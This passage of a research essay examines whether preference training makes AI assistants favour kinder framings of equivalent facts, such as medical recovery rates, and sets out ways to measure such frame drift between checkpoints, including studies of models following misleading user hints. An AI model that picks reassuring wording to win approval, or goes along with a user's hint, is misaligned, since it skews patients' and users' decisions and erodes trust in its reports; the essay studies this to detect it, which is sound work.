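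Its effect isn't necessarily also smaller, though. The search page offered twelve other pieces of information, whereas people in the classic framing experiments often had only one figure to go on and sometimes shifted by two points on a ten-point scale. A patient who asks an assistant one question and stops reading after the recovery rate is in a similar position to the people in those experiments.

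### When a frame stops carrying information

Under the information leakage account, listeners have good reason to respond to a frame because speakers usually choose it according to what is normal. Training an assistant on approval could weaken the link between its choice of frame and what is normal. The patient's inference from "90 recover" would then be a mistake, even though the figure is true.

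Suppose that half of all operations are safer than the usual treatment for the same condition and half are riskier. A surgeon uses the favourable frame for 80% of the safer ones and 40% of the riskier ones. A patient who hears it can work out that

P(safer, given the favourable frame) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

Now suppose that an assistant starts with the surgeon's habits, and that training multiplies its odds of using the favourable frame by 7.4, as in the earlier example, whether the operation is safer or riskier. The assistant would then use it for 97% of the safer operations and 83% of the riskier ones, and the patient's calculation should become

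0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.83) = 54%

Patients can now learn almost nothing about the operation from the favourable frame. The unfavourable frame becomes more informative, since 84% of the operations described that way are riskier, up from 75%, but patients would see it in only 10% of answers, down from 40%. If they kept interpreting the assistant's wording as they would a surgeon's, they would on average estimate a 62% chance that their operation was a safer one, when the true figure is 50%.

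These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the assistant's wording was informative before preference training. If the model had picked up "90 recover" from hospital leaflets and used it for every operation, preference training would not remove any information. Patients who interpreted the wording as they would a surgeon's would be mistaken with or without that training.

People can adjust when a speaker has a reason to mislead them. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie paired 146 students as messenger and guesser. The messenger chose a frame, and the guesser tried to infer the reference point, the normal level against which to judge the figure. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point when the guess was right. For the next 16, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong.

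When the players cooperated, messengers chose frames according to the reference point, and guessers drew different inferences from different frames. Neither pattern was statistically significant once the players were competing. Guessers had apparently learned to ignore the frames because they were no longer informative. The competitive rounds always came second, so tiredness might have contributed to the change, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the inferences disappeared completely.

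Users of an assistant would find it much harder to adapt. The guessers knew how the messenger scored points and got feedback after each round. A patient probably doesn't know that ratings shaped the assistant's wording. She may also ask about only one operation, and even if it goes badly, she won't learn whether it was riskier than the alternatives.

The assistant isn't the user's opponent, and it may have given her accurate and useful answers about dozens of other things, so she has good reason to trust it in general. A habit of choosing pleasant wording could survive in an otherwise reliable assistant because users have so little reason to suspect it.

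Xu and colleagues found some evidence that less trusting users discount what an assistant tells them. Benefit summaries moved attitudes more among people who trusted AI more, and the effect was statistically significant only for those whose trust was above about 3.4 on a six-point scale. But general distrust is a crude defence, because someone who ignores everything an assistant says about benefits will also ignore real ones.

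If the framing effect works partly by association, a patient who knew that the assistant always used the kinder wording might still feel better about the operation after reading it.

### When a favourable frame helps

People who expect a side effect are more likely to experience it, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Warnings can therefore cause some of the symptoms they describe, and kinder wording might prevent those symptoms without hiding the risk.

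Barnes, Faasse and colleagues (2019), in *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, reviewed the experiments on this. Four of them compared the share of people who would get a side effect with the share who would not:

| Treatment | People | Result with the favourable frame |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine | 292 patients with heart or lung disease | Fewer side effects and less absence from work |
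| Dummy pill, supposedly for anxiety | 75 healthy volunteers | Fewer side effects after 15 minutes, no difference after 24 hours |
| Dummy pill, supposedly a well-known medicine | 203 healthy volunteers | 32% reported side effects, compared with 47% |
| Sham brain stimulation | 99 healthy volunteers | No significant difference in headaches |

The benefits that did appear were small, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.24. The third experiment is also less convincing than it looks, because its two leaflets differed in more than framing. One called headache an "uncommon side effect" that 80% of people would avoid, and the other called it a "very common side effect" that more than 1 in 10 would get.

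The vaccine study is the most relevant because it involved real patients and a real treatment. They read either that 60% of people would not get a sore arm or that 40% would. Three days later, those who read the favourable version reported less muscle pain and fewer chills.

Patients in both groups overestimated the risk, and those who had read the favourable version came closer to the true figure. The favourable version therefore did not undermine patients' consent by making them underestimate the risk. If patients generally overestimate the risk of side effects, an assistant that gives both frames equal weight could leave them with a less accurate picture than one that uses only the favourable frame. However, this was the only study in the review that measured perceived risk, so the result may not apply to other treatments.

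The benefit also depends on when the patient reads the answer. If she has already had the vaccine, telling her that most people don't get a sore arm may spare her some discomfort without affecting her decision. But a patient who is still deciding needs to weigh the side effects against the benefits, and the same reassuring wording may also sway her choice.

A doctor can take this difference into account, and so could an assistant if the patient mentioned whether she had already had the injection. Ordinary ratings would do little to teach the assistant this distinction, because raters usually score an answer as soon as they have read it. They can reward it for sounding reassuring without knowing whether a patient's arm hurt three days later.

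## How to test for frame drift between training checkpoints

Preference training could change an assistant's framing in two ways, which need separate tests. Frame sensitivity is how much a model's judgement changes when someone rewords its input in an equivalent frame. Frame choice is which frame the model uses when it states a fact itself. One checkpoint might rate an operation as equally safe however a leaflet words the recovery figure, yet always tell patients how many people recover rather than how many don't. Another might explain the figures evenly but recommend the operation more often to patients who quote the recovery rate. Frame drift is a change in either frame sensitivity or frame choice from one checkpoint to a later one.

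Measuring frame choice, or which wording a policy uses to state a fact, directly tests whether training on ratings makes the policy use kinder wording. Frame sensitivity, or how much a model's answers change with the wording of its input, matters more when the model gives recommendations or grades other models' answers.

### Measuring frame sensitivity

The researcher describes the same option to the model in each frame, in separate conversations, and asks for a rating on one scale. Writing *r* for the rating:

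sensitivity = average of [*r*(favourable) − *r*(unfavourable)]

Suppose a model rates the safety of many operations from 1 to 7. Before preference training, it averages 5.2 in the favourable frame and 4.8 in the unfavourable one, so its score, the difference between them, is 0.4. Afterwards it averages 5.9 and 4.9, a score of 1.0, so the drift is 0.6 points.

The score should be signed because an erratic model's ratings vary with any change in wording. If favourable wording raised half of its ratings by a point and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average size of the change would be 1, but the signed score would be 0. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) likewise separates framing effects, which have a direction, from general instability.

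The closest published design is FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It contains 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four possible chances of success. Seven models rated each decision's risk from 1 to 5 and recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain". On average, they rated the same decision 0.285 points riskier (95% CI 0.259 to 0.311) when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success.

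The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". A researcher who counted only outright reversals would have concluded that framing hardly mattered.

The difference in risk ratings also depended on the chance of success, falling from 0.535 points at 20% to 0.109 at 80%. A test that used only operations with high success rates might therefore find little sensitivity to framing. The test also needs to use the same items for both checkpoints, since a different mix of success rates could look like drift.

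The rating scale also has to stay the same across checkpoints. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average error on an attribute-framing task was about 11 percentage points with a 100-point scale and about 22 percentage points with a 23-point scale.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses a signed score from −1 to 1, which averaged 0.41 for framing across 20 models. A simulated model that answered at random scored 0.01, so the test itself doesn't seem to create a framing effect. But the formula divides the difference between two ratings by the larger one, so ratings of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.5, while ratings of 7 and 6 give only 0.14. If training raised all of a model's ratings equally, its score would fall even though the gap in points stayed the same.

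A plain difference is safer for comparing checkpoints, but it also shrinks when ratings reach the top of the scale, so the researcher should report the average rating in each frame as well.

Failed answers can also make a model look unbiased. The smallest model in that evaluation, Llama 3.2 1B, scored only 0.10 for framing, but across all the bias tests it failed to choose an option in 33% of cases. Base models often struggle to follow instructions, so a rise in sensitivity after fine-tuning may come partly from the model learning to answer the question.

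### Writing the prompts for frame choice

To measure frame choice, the researcher gives the model some facts and asks it to explain them to a user. The facts about the operation can come in three versions:

- Favourable source: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication."
- Unfavourable source: "10 in 100 patients have a serious complication."
- Neutral source: "Patients: 100. Recovered without a serious complication: 90. Had a serious complication: 10."

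The one-sided sources show whether the model keeps or changes the frame it receives, and the neutral sources show which frame it picks when given both counts. Half of the neutral sources should list the complications first, in case the model tends to repeat what it reads first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, found that the order of the material affected the model's output about a quarter as much as the framing did.

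Neutral wording is hard to write. Zhang and colleagues treat comparisons with their neutral prompts as secondary because those prompts still state the chance of the good outcome. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) point out in *FramingQA* that a yes/no question can't be neutral, because it has to name one of the possible answers. Giving the raw counts for both outcomes avoids the problem.

The request should be identical in every prompt, for instance "Explain this result to a patient who is deciding whether to have the operation." Asking about safety leads to a different figure than asking about risk, so the two should be separate conditions.

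Someone must also check that each pair is equivalent. In FrameBench-HPS, a program confirmed that the two probabilities added up to 100%, and two people read every scenario for changed facts or loaded words. They rewrote any that failed and checked them again. The wording "10 in 100 patients suffer a serious complication" should fail such a check, because "suffer" adds emotion that the favourable version lacks.

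Many pairs differ from one another only in the name of the treatment, the figures and the outcome, so a language model can write them from a template. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* fills in each shared blank once and uses the same text in both versions, so that they don't differ by accident. Its researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found flaws in three.

Each frame also needs several wordings, so that testers don't mistake a model's response to one phrase for a response to the frame. Kim and colleagues use three paraphrases of many of their questions. They also include negated forms, such as "This is not a consumer question, correct?", so that a model can't do well just by agreeing.

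The test items should be new, since a model may recognise famous framing problems from its training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a larger framing effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a new scenario than on a textbook one. The study used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference may not be due to familiarity.

Some prompts could also state the complication rate of the usual treatment, set so that the operation looks unusually safe in half of them and unusually risky in the other half. This would show whether training makes the model's choice of frame depend less on how the operation compares with the usual treatment.

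### Collecting and coding the answers

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same checkpoint may write "90 recover" on one attempt and "10 have a complication" on the next. The researcher should collect several answers to each prompt, say five, using the same instructions and settings for every checkpoint. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) compared checkpoints on 230 requests for advice, using the same temperature (the setting for randomness) and no system prompt throughout.

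Five answers about one operation are weaker evidence than single answers about five operations, because all five share the quirks of one prompt. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. They sampled whole scenarios, keeping all the responses to each scenario together.

For each answer, a coder records:

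- which frame comes first;
- whether both frames appear;
- whether the answer softens the risk, for example by calling a serious complication "a setback";
- whether the figure is wrong or missing.

Softened words need a separate count because they are spin rather than a choice between equivalent frames. Without it, an answer that gives both figures but calls the complications "minor" would look balanced.

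Longer answers have more room for both figures, so length can affect whether both frames appear. DPO lengthened a small model's answers in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment. After training, fewer answers could give the favourable figure alone even as more answers put it first, so the researcher should choose the main measure before seeing the results.

Coders shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote an answer. Headings or a cheerful opening could reveal the later checkpoint, so it is better to show coders only the sentences that state the result, in random order. Zhang and colleagues hid the model, the frame and the model's own ratings from the three people who assessed its answers. The three still agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 for how risky the answer made a decision seem and 0.42 for how certain it sounded. Coders should agree more often about which frame comes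 first, since this requires less judgement.

An AI coder would be cheaper, but AI judges can also respond to framing. The researcher can test for this with mirror-image answers whose correct codes are already known. Suppose the coder detects 95% of switches to the favourable frame but only 80% of switches to the unfavourable one. If a model switched 20% of the time in each direction, the coder would record 19% and 16%, and the model would wrongly appear to lean towards the favourable frame.

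An error like this mostly cancels out in a comparison of two checkpoints if the AI coder makes it equally often for both, but not if one checkpoint's style is harder for it to read. People should therefore code a sample of answers from each checkpoint, including some in which the AI coder found no switch.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes 200 pairs of sources, one favourable and one unfavourable in each pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, she takes one answer to each source from a checkpoint saved just before preference training and one from a checkpoint saved just after. She counts an answer as reworded if it gives only the frame that the source didn't use. These results are invented:

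| Rewording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable source, favourable answer | 12% (24 of 200) | 30% (60 of 200) |
| Favourable source, unfavourable answer | 8% (16 of 200) | 6% (12 of 200) |
| Asymmetry | 4 points | 24 points |

The asymmetry is the first percentage minus the second. It measures frame choice better, because a model that simply paraphrases often will reword sources in both directions.

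To see whether the rise from 24 to 60 could be chance, the researcher looks at what happened to each unfavourable source:

| | Reworded after | Not reworded after |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded before | 16 | 8 |
| Not reworded before | 44 | 132 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the 52 items that changed. If training had no effect on rewording, about as many items should start to show favourable rewording as stop showing it. The statistic is

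(44 − 8)² ÷ (44 + 8) = 24.9

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A result as uneven as 44 to 8 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

However, this only shows that the later checkpoint rewords unfavourable sources more often. If the figure for favourable sources had also risen, from 8% to 26%, the model would simply be rewording both kinds of source more often. McNemar's statistic would be the same, but the asymmetry would still be 4 points.

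The researcher therefore also needs a confidence interval for the 20-point growth in asymmetry. Suppose that 4 of the favourable sources start to show unfavourable rewording and 8 stop showing it. If we treat the results for the two sources in a pair as independent, the 95% interval is about 13 to 27 points. A bootstrap that resamples whole pairs avoids this assumption and also works with several answers per prompt.

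With 200 pairs and a similar amount of switching, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in asymmetry of about 11 points. She would need roughly 1,000 pairs to detect a change of 5 points.

A small test that finds no significant drift is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The researcher should decide beforehand how much drift would matter. If she chose a threshold of 5 points, a confidence interval from −3 to 4 would count as no meaningful drift. An interval from −4 to 12 would also be non-significant, but it would be inconclusive because the drift could be larger than 5 points.

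### Medical questions and the need for a baseline

Two answers to the same prompt can differ, and a study of medical questions shows how much this matters. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built 6,614 pairs of questions from 368 Cochrane reviews. A typical pair asks "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", with a real treatment and condition filled in. The models received the same clinical trial abstracts with both questions, so the evidence supplied couldn't explain any difference in the answers.

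Eight models answered, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer meant that the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or left the matter uncertain. Answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, while answers to the positive question asked twice agreed 76.2% of the time. The change of frame therefore accounts for about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between opposite questions.

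The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, with agreement of 70.7% for opposite frames and 78.4% for the baseline, compared with 72.4% and 75.4% in single questions. A frame drift test with only one-turn prompts could miss drift that appears later in a conversation. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no detectable difference.

A baseline for drift should include repeated answers to both positively and negatively framed questions. Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions, so we can't rule out that negative questions produce less consistent answers. Their measure also counts disagreements without showing whether the positive question led to the more favourable answer, as we would expect if the models were going along with the user.

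The AI evaluator is another weakness. It got 66.7% of answers right on a harder medical benchmark, and the researchers didn't systematically check its judgments in this study. Random mistakes would lower agreement in both conditions and probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

Coders should look for frames specifically, because two answers can share nearly all their words and still reach different conclusions. In the same study, general measures of similarity, such as how many medical terms or citations two answers shared, barely distinguished opposite frames from the baseline.

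These questions test how models respond to a user's framing, which is related to frame sensitivity but isn't the same. "Is X safe?" and "Is X dangerous?" are not two statements of one fact. The agreement rates also don't measure frame choice, since the models could word their conclusions freely.

### Probabilities that move while choices stay the same

Framing can affect a model without changing any of its answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In one task, Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, with both options worded as gains or as losses.

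Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses to a newly written version of the task, but the loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 10.67 percentage points. People usually do the opposite and take more risks when they face losses. In the original textbook version, the loss wording raised the gamble's probability by 34.31 points, though Jev chose the gamble in only 15 of 500 responses.

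Such hidden shifts matter if software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles a request automatically when the model gives its answer a probability of at least 80%. If that probability fell from 83% to 77%, the system would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer hadn't changed.

Suppose a checkpoint writes "90 recover" with a probability of 1%, and preference training multiplies the odds by 7.4, as in the earlier calculation for a 55% preference. The probability rises to about 7%. A researcher who took only the most likely answer from each checkpoint would see no frame drift, but a longer training run might make the favourable wording the most likely answer.

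With an open model, the researcher can measure this directly. She gives both checkpoints the same prompt and calculates how likely each is to continue with the favourable sentence or the unfavourable one:

log-odds = log *P*(favourable sentence) − log *P*(unfavourable sentence)

The drift is the difference in log-odds between checkpoints. In the earlier calculation it would be 2.0, whatever the log-odds were at the first checkpoint. A model may favour a sentence because it is short or uses common words, but this has little effect on the drift if both checkpoints do so equally. However, two fixed sentences can't represent every way of stating the risk, so the researcher still needs to count frames in freely written answers.

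Jev's results also show why a test needs many scenarios. The framing shift went in opposite directions in the two versions, and each version had only one scenario. Asking the same question 250 times gives a precise estimate for that question, but it can't show which direction is typical. The order of the options also changed the size of the shift. In the new version, the shift was 14.22 points when the certain outcome came first and 7.11 when the gamble came first.

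### Isolating one stage of training

Comparing checkpoints can show that framing changed during a training stage, but not always why. Comparing unrelated models gives even weaker evidence of the cause. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a choice raised the share of answers picking one option from 4.3% to 68.8% across several model families. The paper cautions that, because the study was observational, it can't attribute differences in sensitivity to how developers aligned the models.

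Public checkpoints from a single model are better because they share a base model. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints for the base model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Tülu 3 has them for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reinforcement learning on checkable problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits Tülu 3 picked up in fine-tuning sometimes grew and sometimes faded in later stages, with no clear pattern. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss such changes.

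*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes comparisons between training checkpoints as observational. Each stage brings new data as well as a new training method. If OLMo-2 used more favourable frames after DPO, the cause could be the raters' preference for those frames or something else in the preference data, such as longer answers or a different mix of topics.

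Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how to separate these causes by training the models themselves. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually gave different answers. They then varied the share of training examples that matched one group's answers, from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models along five paths:

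| Path | Stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO |
| 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO |
| 4 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO |
| 5 | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mix of opinions, so the models usually reached the last stage without a strong lean. A lean that appeared afterwards therefore came mainly from that stage.

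Models from all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data when tested on reworded training questions. The effect was weakest in the two paths that ended with GRPO. Paths 4 and 5 gave different results despite containing the same stages, which shows that the order of the stages matters. The exaggeration also shrank when the models reasoned before answering, so a test of drift should use the same reasoning setting for every checkpoint.

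In a further experiment, the researchers started with models that already leaned towards one group. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the lean, but DPO on balanced data mostly left it in place. A preference for favourable frames learned from example answers might persist through DPO in the same way, even if raters had no preference between frames. This is only an analogy, because the models were picking numbered survey options that expressed different opinions, not choosing between equivalent statements of a fact.

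A researcher could fine-tune a base model on example answers that use each frame equally often, then make two copies. She would train both copies with DPO on the same pairs of answers, but the favourable frame would win 55% of the time for the first copy and 50% for the second. Everything else about the answers would stay the same. If only the first copy came to use the favourable frame more often, the preference in the ratings would be the likely cause.

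Adding GRPO before or after DPO would show whether the result depended on the order of training. The researcher should also repeat each path with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Otherwise, a difference between the two copies could be ordinary variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues ran all five paths with two extra seeds, and the exaggeration persisted.

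## What comparisons of checkpoints have found

A search found no studies that track frame choice from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers have often measured frame sensitivity in finished models. For example, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models given no extra information chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses instead of gains. Without an earlier checkpoint for comparison, a result like this can't show whether training caused the sensitivity.

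The studies that compare checkpoints measure properties related to favourable framing, such as a model's estimate of the chance of success or how easily a hint changes its answer. Early results were mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes one study that found some biases of earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, and another that found instruction tuning can introduce biases the base model lacked.

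### Estimates of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models about 60 short scenarios with no stated odds, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothes shop thinking of selling online. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability of success and the probability of failure, as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The two estimates should add up to 100. The researchers calculate a score called Skew:

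Skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the estimate for success and *s*⁻ is the estimate for failure. They average the score over all the scenarios and call the average optimistic if it is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

To see what training does to the score, they compared eleven base models with the chat models that developers had made from them:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change | Usable base answers |
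|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | about 60% |
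| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | about 60% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that Qwen's developers may reward truthfulness more, while Llama's may reward helpfulness more. Chat models also go through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing these pairs can't isolate the effect of preference training.

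Some base models often failed to answer in the required format, and the answers they did give may be unrepresentative. This makes the Mistral comparison nearly worthless. The Llama result is more reliable because the two smallest Llama models, whose scores rose the most, nearly always gave usable answers.

When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the finished models repeated it exactly and the score was zero. So an assistant that had the operation's record would presumably put recovery at 90% and complications at 10%, whichever it was asked about. This result doesn't show which figure it would mention to a patient who hadn't specifically asked for either.

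### What the score measures

The formula for Skew simplifies to *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change the score. An estimate of 80% for success and 30% for failure scores +10, as does the reverse. Very optimistic estimates of 95% for success and 5% for failure score zero.

The paper's opening example is a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. These estimates score −15, which would count as pessimism, even though the model rates success as more than four times as likely as failure. The formula isn't a misprint, because a worked example in the appendix also uses it, where estimates of 72% and 20% score −8 and the response is labelled pessimistic.

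By itself, then, Skew detects whether a model claims too much or too little in total. It doesn't detect optimism. Cho and Koshiyama also report the average of each estimate for six finished models, which might show a direction that the total hides. The last column below subtracts the failure estimate from the success estimate:

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
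| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Five of these models are classed as optimistic, but three of the five on average rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, classed as optimistic, leaned further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model classed as pessimistic. The separate success and failure estimates therefore undermine the reading of the overall score as optimism or pessimism. The paper partly acknowledges this by describing GPT-5.4-mini's score as inflation of both estimates. It defines classical optimism as a success estimate above 50 and a failure estimate below 50, and none of the six models meets that definition.

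Subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't measure bias either, because nobody knows how often such students pass or such shops succeed. If most of the ventures would fail, a model that gave failure the higher estimate would be right. The difference would still be useful for comparing checkpoints, since both would face the same scenarios, and a rise after training would mean the model had become more optimistic. The paper doesn't report the component scores for any of the eleven base and chat pairs, but the researchers say they have released all the responses, so someone else could calculate them.

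Skew captures one kind of frame sensitivity. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of success when asked about success, and a 45% chance of failure when asked about failure. The second answer implies a 55% chance of success, so changing the question moves the model's estimate by 15 points, which is its Skew. A positive score means that a model gives an outcome a higher probability when the question names it.

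On this reading, training made the Llama models lean more towards whatever the question named. It made the Qwen models lean less that way, but not always more consistent. The paper describes Qwen's training as compressing the bias in all five pairs, yet the bias in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B ended further from zero than it started.

Cho and Koshiyama argue that a tendency to please the user isn't the cause, because the score hardly changed when they rewrote scenarios to be about "you" or a friend. But this result doesn't rule out a general tendency to agree with any suggestion in a question, which would raise both estimates.

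A smaller test with seven models has the same problem. When asked how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario were, all seven scored between +16 and +42. The paper interprets this as evidence that models give opportunities more weight than risks. But a model that rated both at 65 out of 100 would score +30, so the models may have found both important. When asked how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, six of the seven had negative scores, which could mean they were reluctant to recommend either.

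### Hints that point to a wrong answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 to study how models respond to misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. In one type of hint, the user says "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. Other hints include an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and an invented earlier answer attributed to the model.

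The researchers define susceptibility as the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the wrong option it points to. They compared each DPO checkpoint with the final one, using only questions that both answered correctly without the hint. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the rises remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the changes for one set of hints, whose wording ranged from a random guess to a plain opinion:

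| Model | Change in susceptibility (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +7.4 |
| OLMo-2 13B | +1.5 |
| OLMo-2 32B | +3.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.1 |

The null result for the largest model is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the last training stage changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as it changed the 8B model's.

The final stage of both recipes uses tasks with checkable answers and does not use human ratings directly. A model can therefore become more responsive to irrelevant hints during this stage without raters rewarding agreement. Similarly, if a final checkpoint used more favourable frames than the DPO checkpoint before it, something other than new ratings would have to explain the increase.

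Reinforcement learning may not make models more suggestible in every way. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites an evaluation in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models. Because the evaluation compares different models, it can't show which part of their training helped.

Gupta and colleagues also show that the result of comparing a tuned model with its base model can reverse when the prompt format changes. In chat format, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B never followed a hint, while the tuned version followed 47.5% of them. In plain text, the base model followed 75.1% and the tuned model 58.4%. The chat results suggest that tuning created the tendency to follow hints, while the plain-text results suggest that tuning reduced it. Base models are trained on little chat-formatted text, and the base model answered few questions correctly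 in that format, so the chat comparison rests on only 40 questions.

After fine-tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, the Llama base model followed hints in chat format at least as often as the fully fine-tuned Tülu 3 model. A habit may therefore become more common after fine-tuning only because the model has learned to take part in a conversation.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), by some of the same researchers, had reported that four of five base models switched answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions. The later findings suggest that prompt format could account for much of a gap like this. Format could also affect the OptimismBench scores, since long instructions and a required answer format are much more familiar to a chat model than to a base model. A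 test of frame drift that started from a base model would need a plain-text version of every prompt.

### Features of the preference data

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, connect changes during DPO to the answers the model trained on. They gave models a passage and a question about it, and measured which features of a passage made a model more likely to use it. In two of their three datasets, the passage contradicted common knowledge, so a model that gave the passage's answer had probably used the passage to answer.

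Supervised fine-tuning made all four models rely more on short, fluent passages that resembled the question. The effect of DPO then depended on the model and its data. A small Llama model trained on OLMo-2's preference data returned to roughly how it had behaved before fine-tuning. A larger one trained on Tülu 3's preference data relied even more on passages that resembled the question.

The researchers then compared the chosen and rejected answers in each preference dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the question averaged 0.158 for chosen answers and 0.150 for rejected ones in the small model's data, and 0.192 and 0.161 in the larger model's. Across the features they measured, the direction of a model's leaning after DPO broadly matched the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers. The match was weaker on the third dataset, which asked models to check claims.

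This is suggestive, but the chosen answers were more similar than the rejected ones in both datasets, so the direction of the difference alone can't explain why the leaning towards similar passages faded in one model and grew in the other. The size of the difference might explain it, but one model is also larger than the other, and the researchers didn't train the same model on both datasets.

### Auditing preference data for frames

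If differences between chosen and rejected answers predict what DPO will teach, a developer could look for a lean towards favourable frames before training starts. The audit would have four steps:

1. Find pairs in which both answers state the same figure and the figure has two equivalent frames.
2. Have coders record the frame in each answer, without knowing which answer won.
3. Take the pairs in which one answer is favourable and the other unfavourable, and count how often the favourable one won.
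4. Repeat the count separately for questions about safety and questions about risk, in case opposite preferences cancel out.

Suppose 2,000 pairs pass the first step, and both answers use the same frame in 1,600 of them. In the other 400, the favourable answer wins 220 times. The favourable frame is then only 2 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones, because most pairs don't differ in framing, but it wins 55% of the pairs that do. If the answers were otherwise equal, this preference could take a policy from 50% to 88% favourable frames at β = 0.1. The developer should therefore report the win rate as well as the overall difference.

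Even 400 usable pairs are too few to detect a 55% preference reliably, so an audit of a small dataset could easily miss one. In a large enough dataset, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. For example, Wangsajaya and colleagues report a statistically significant difference of 0.1 characters between chosen and rejected answers that average about 1,844 characters.

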